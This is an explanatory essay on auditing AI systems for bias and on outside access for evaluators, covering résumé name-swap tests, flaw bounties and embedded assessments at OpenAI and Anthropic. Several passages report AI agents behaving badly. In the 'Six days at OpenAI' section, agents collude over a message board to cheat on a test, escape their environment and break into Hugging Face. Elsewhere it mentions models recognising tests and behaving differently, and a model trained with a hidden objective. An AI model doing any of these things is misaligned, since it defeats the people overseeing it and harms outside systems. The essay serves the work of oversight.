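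A single organisation's cases can be badly misleading. In a simulation with 20 auditors whose data were similar, the middle 90 percent of their estimates of the gap between groups spanned 14 percentage points. When their data differed greatly, the estimates spanned 181 points, out of a possible 200, and many had the wrong sign. Adding the auditors' counts together gives the same result as one auditor holding all the data. Averaging the 20 estimates doesn't solve the problem, because it gives an auditor with three cases from one group as much influence as an auditor with 3,000.

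But a participant who secretly works for the provider could report false counts. In one simulated audit, a model's rate of flagging comments as toxic differed by 22.8 percentage points between comments about Christians and comments about Muslims. Two dishonest participants out of 22 were enough to make the model appear fair. Discarding unusual reports would be a poor remedy because it could also exclude an honest hospital with unusual patients.

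Biswas and colleagues therefore divide the audit into rounds and limit how many queries each participant can report per round. They compare each participant's new counts with its earlier ones. An honest participant draws from the same pool of cases every time, so its results stay fairly steady, while a dishonest one has to keep adjusting its counts to cancel out everyone else's. The other participants give less weight to reports that fluctuate too much.

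In tests, this defence reduced the error in the estimated gap by up to 78 percent on average compared with no defence. A moderately or very unfair model never passed, even when 49 percent of the participants were dishonest. Models close to the threshold were harder to judge, because a small error could change the verdict.

The tests assumed that the dishonest participants did not coordinate, although a provider that had recruited several would have good reason to coordinate them. They also assumed that the provider could not tell the auditors' queries from its other traffic. A hospital that already uses the model every day easily meets that condition, but a campaign group that opens an account for the audit may not.

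## Auditing general-purpose AI, 2023 to 2026

The language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have many uses, unlike COMPAS, which scored defendants, or the pymetrics models, which scored job applicants. The same model may rank applicants for one company, answer patients' questions for another and mark essays for a school, and its developer may not know about any of these uses. A bias in the model can affect all of them, but it may take a different form in each.

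A general-purpose model has no selection rate until someone uses it to make a decision. The auditor has to choose the task, write the instructions, supply the applicants or patients, and decide how to classify written answers as yes or no. In earlier audits, the provider had made most of these choices.

### The same résumé under two names

A name-swap test adapts the correspondence study to language models. It usually goes like this:

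1. The auditor writes a task, such as deciding whether to interview an applicant, and collects résumés for it.
2. The auditor picks names that most people associate with one sex and one racial group.
3. The auditor makes copies of each résumé that differ only in the name.
4. Each copy goes to the model in a new conversation, so that the other copies cannot influence the answer.
5. The auditor records the decision and repeats the query, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time.
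6. The auditor compares the decisions on copies of the same résumé.

An auditor can send a model 1,000 résumés, each once under the name Greg and once under the name Jamal. An employer would notice the duplicates, but a model retains nothing from the first copy when the second arrives in a new conversation. The auditor can therefore compare both outcomes for each résumé, which makes small gaps much easier to detect.

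| | Jamal accepted | Jamal rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Greg accepted | 460 | 40 |
| Greg rejected | 20 | 480 |

Greg gets 500 interviews and Jamal gets 480, a gap of 2 percentage points. The 940 résumés that got the same answer under both names tell the auditor nothing about which name the model favours. If the name made no difference, the other 60 should split about evenly, like coin tosses. With b résumés accepted only as Greg and c accepted only as Jamal, the test is

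z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

which gives 20 / √60, or about 2.6, so the gap is statistically significant. If the auditor had instead sent 1,000 résumés as Greg and a different 1,000 as Jamal, the same selection rates would have given a z of only 0.9.

Some of those 60 changes may have nothing to do with the name. To find out how many, the auditor can send each Greg résumé twice and count how often the answer changes, as Hannak and colleagues did with their two blank browsers. The auditor also needs to test many names, since a result for one Greg and one Jamal might reflect something peculiar to either name.

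*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by having them score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs, with the applicants' apparent sex and race assigned at random. The models gave women higher scores than men with similar experience, education and skills, and gave Black men lower scores than comparable applicants. An and colleagues calculated that, at a given cut-off, these differences could change an applicant's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

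Karvonen and Marks tested more realistic instructions the same year in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. Earlier studies had suggested that telling a model not to discriminate could remove the gaps. Karvonen and Marks added details that a real employer might supply, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page and an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, despite the instruction not to discriminate. The gaps all favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men.

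The two studies' results agree for women but are opposite for Black men. Both studies included GPT-4o, but they used different résumés and instructions, so both results could be correct for the conditions tested. Newer models have since replaced most of those in either study, so the figures are weak evidence about the models now on sale. Sensitivity to wording has persisted. In Cyberey and colleagues' 2026 credit test, the size of the gap between men and women depended on the first names used.

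A large sample therefore makes an audit look more reliable than it is. Sending 361,000 résumés gives a very precise estimate of the gap under one set of instructions, but an employer who writes different instructions may get a different gap. An auditor with a fixed budget would often learn more by testing 50 versions of the instructions with fewer résumés each.

### From the model to the product

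If a company builds hiring software on a language model but removes applicants' names before the model receives them, a name-swap test of the model reveals little about the software. The company may instead leave the names in and add a rule that widens the gap between groups. Even if it changes nothing, the effect of a given bias depends on how many people the employer wants to interview.

Suppose a model's scores follow the same bell curve for two groups, except that bias lowers every score in group B by a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of their spread). The employer sets one cut-off for everybody.

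| Cut-off | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selects half of group A | 50% | 46% | 0.92 |
| Selects 5% of group A | 5% | 4.05% | 0.81 |
| Selects 1% of group A | 1% | 0.76% | 0.76 |

The model and its bias are the same in each row, but an employer that interviews half its applicants easily passes the four-fifths rule, while one that interviews only the top 1% fails it. No test of the model alone could show which would happen. The audit of Barcelona's employment agency found that staff complicated matters further by changing the balance of men and women after the software had finished.

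Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same point about another danger, that a company might lose control of its own AI. It argues that many such risks depend as much on the procedures and monitoring around a model as on the model itself. It also lists evaluation awareness among the limits of testing, because models increasingly show signs of recognising tests and may behave differently when they do. A batch of résumés identical except for the name could well be recognisable as a test, although an auditor can make the test harder to spot by mixing the résumés with ordinary requests.

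### Where to send a flaw report

Someone who finds bias in a hiring product built on a language model may not know whether to tell the employer, the software firm or the model's developer. The same flaw may also exist in other developers' models. By contrast, a shop that leaks invoices can usually fix the problem itself.

Longpre and colleagues, who had proposed a safe harbour for AI researchers in 2024, took up this problem in 2025. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* recommended that researchers report flaws on a standard form and follow agreed rules of engagement, which would make reports easier to reproduce and sort. It also recommended that developers run disclosure programmes modelled on bug bounties, with a broad scope and legal protection for researchers. Its third recommendation was that the field build shared infrastructure to pass each report on to everyone affected, because some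 flaws affect several companies' models, as when the same prompt defeats the safeguards on all of them.

For bias, the standard form might be the most useful of these. A developer can do little with a complaint that a chatbot "is racist", but if the complaint includes the model version, the exact instructions, the names and the number of runs, the developer can repeat the test and check whether the gap remains.

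The AI companies' own bounties have mostly paid for other things. Under the rules of its security bounty in 2024, OpenAI directed reports about its models' behaviour to a feedback form. It promised safe harbour for that research but offered rewards for work on model safety only in "very limited cases". In March 2026 it opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty for problems that are not conventional security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). The new bounty covers AI agents that outsiders can hijack, leaks of proprietary information and ways around account restrictions.

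OpenAI's list of flaws it rewards does not include bias. The company may reward unlisted flaws case by case if they create a direct path to harming users and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". It excludes getting a model to use rude language. A biased model could harm users directly, but retraining it is hardly a discrete step, so someone reporting bias would have trouble meeting both conditions.

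Google and Anthropic both offered rewards for finding AI flaws in 2025, but neither offer was a bounty for bias. Google's programme, which opened in October, excluded problems with the content its models produce and asked people to report those through the feedback tools in its products. In May, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many questions.

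Bias fits the usual procedure badly. Under OpenAI's terms, a report that someone can hijack an agent counts only if the attack works at least half the time. The invented model above changed its answer for just 60 of 1,000 résumés. A reviewer who tried one résumé would see no difference 94 percent of the time, and a third of the changes favoured Jamal, so the bias is visible only in the totals.

### Bounties under strain

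By early 2026, bug bounties were struggling with false reports, even though reviewers could check them. AI had made it easy to write a plausible report of a nonexistent flaw. The open-source project curl, whose data-transfer software is used in many devices and programs, shut its bounty on 1 February after months of junk submissions. The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards finding flaws in widely used open-source software, also paused. Google temporarily stopped taking product vulnerability reports through its open-source reward programme, according to SecurityWeek.

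In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), curl's maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that security reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which was itself more than double that of earlier years. Nearly all of them showed signs of AI use, but most were now very good. Between 15 and 16 percent described a confirmed vulnerability, which matched or slightly exceeded the rate before the flood of AI-written reports. Many more reports than before identified other kinds of bugs. Stenberg expected curl to publish close to 50 vulnerabilities in 2026.

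The project had closed its bounty at about the time the AI tools improved. Ending the bounty may have put off people who were sending junk in the hope of a reward, but it can't easily explain why the number of reports doubled. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in a social media poll that they had noticed the same trend. The poll was informal, but it also suggests that better tools were the main cause. The new difficulty is keeping up with reports of real flaws, and Stenberg expected that some projects would not manage this without more maintainers.

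Bias reports could bring back the earlier problem in a form that is harder to spot. If an AI agent tested an unbiased model on 1,000 combinations of group pair, task and wording, about 50 would show a significant difference by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The agent could report only those 50, with genuine transcripts and correct statistics, and no single report would contain anything false.

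A curl developer can run the code and see whether it crashes. To check one of these 50 reports, the company would have to repeat the whole comparison on new résumés, which takes 2,000 queries for a test the size of the invented one. About two or three of the 50 would pass again by chance. Checking all 50 would take 100,000 queries, which a large developer could easily afford. It could automate the work by asking reporters to submit a test that it can rerun with fresh names and hidden résumés. Globus-Harris and colleagues' bounty worked on the same principle. But someone would still have to judge whether a confirmed gap matters, and in which products.

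### Six days at OpenAI

A bounty pays outsiders for what they can find without internal access. In the summer of 2026, an incident at OpenAI increased the pressure on AI companies to give evaluators that access.

In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and data. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had used a message board to cheat on a test together. Around 700 of them joined the attack, which was meant to obtain the answers (Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*). An OpenAI team had already observed an agent using a message board in late May.

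In the only outside investigation, two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. They published their findings in August 2026 as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Goyal and colleagues, OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions in advance, the investigators could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything not already public.

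Nearly all the investigators' data came from 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research explains that the agreed scope excluded the agents' use of unsanctioned message boards from May and the continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, both of which OpenAI had disclosed. The scope covered only how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, so the investigation could describe the attack in detail but not establish why OpenAI had failed to stop it.

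The investigators also had too many records to read by hand, so they used OpenAI's own models to sort the evidence. Perrigo (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* that they used an estimated $400,000 of credits and warned that relying on these models could weaken their findings. With only three people and six days, they had little chance of noticing if the models shared a blind spot with the agents under investigation or were biased towards them.

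OpenAI narrowed the investigation mainly by limiting the questions, and less by using its right to redact. In a summary reprinted by the website beSpacific (2026), METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted otherwise.

### Moving in

Apollo Research argued in September that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the trouble began much earlier in development. It called for embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Apollo might benefit from such work, but its argument about timing holds regardless, because an auditor who receives a model just before its release cannot test what earlier versions did inside the company.

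Anthropic and OpenAI both promised employee-like access that month. Anthropic announced in October that a METR team had begun work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The company gave six METR employees equipment, office space and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to redact certain sensitive information.

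In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which models learn from rewards. Apollo will study whether models try to subvert the controls on them or their successors, and Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception and manipulation. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

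| Assessment | Team and length | What they can see | Limits on what they publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 3 people, 6 days | Records of the agents, mostly from one week | OpenAI may redact anything non-public |
| METR at Anthropic | 6 people | Employee-like access, including internal tools | Anthropic may redact sensitive information but not block a report |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 6 people, 4 months | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; approved staff | OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
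| Transluce at OpenAI | 6 weeks | A handful of models, their written reasoning and selected internal tests | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |

OpenAI's terms fall short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

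Conversations with staff matter because an assessor who doesn't know that a document exists can't ask for it. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve the company before discussing anything of substance. According to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say that it refused.

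OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October, whatever the reason for it, might also make employees hesitate to talk to an assessor. OpenAI said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The Associated Press reported that one of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR.

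### Access and independence

Goyal and colleagues describe an experiment that suggests deep access helps auditors. Several teams tried to discover a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a language model. A team that could inspect the model's weights and training data found it, and a team limited to sending queries did not.

But access on these terms leaves the company in control of much of the evidence. METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, a question nobody outside could have answered. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could reveal that there were redactions and describe in general terms what was missing. It also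 noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might have disagreed.

The early auditors of deployed systems had no inside access, but others could check their work. Anyone could collect the same portraits as Buolamwini and Gebru, buy the same face software service and check their figures. IBM rebuilt the set of portraits and ran its own test. Nobody outside Anthropic can check METR's report this way.

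Payment is a smaller concern here than in the pymetrics audit. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot either. Goodfire's position is less clear, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

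An unpaid assessor can still depend on a company for access. OpenAI approves the individual Transluce staff who take part and decides whether they may see more than the agreement provides. Transluce also has a reason not to antagonise OpenAI, because it hopes to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment, on terms the two have yet to settle. Several conditions reduce this risk. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes there. But the public will learn nothing specific about the models that OpenAI uses only internally, where the Hugging Face attack began.

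None of these assessments is about discrimination. OpenAI's first round covers whether models follow their developers' intentions and whether safeguards work during training and internal use. Assessors with the same kind of access could answer questions about bias that a name-swap test cannot, such as whether a chatbot gives worse medical advice to real users who write in a dialect. The company would have to let them study its users' conversations, which raises the privacy problem that Facebook cited against the Ad Observatory.

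Anthropic has compared METR's staff to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Banks can't choose or dismiss their examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI invited their assessors and could decline to renew the arrangement. California's law on advanced AI requires developers to report only a few kinds of incidents, mostly those involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. According to Goyal and colleagues, the law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach.
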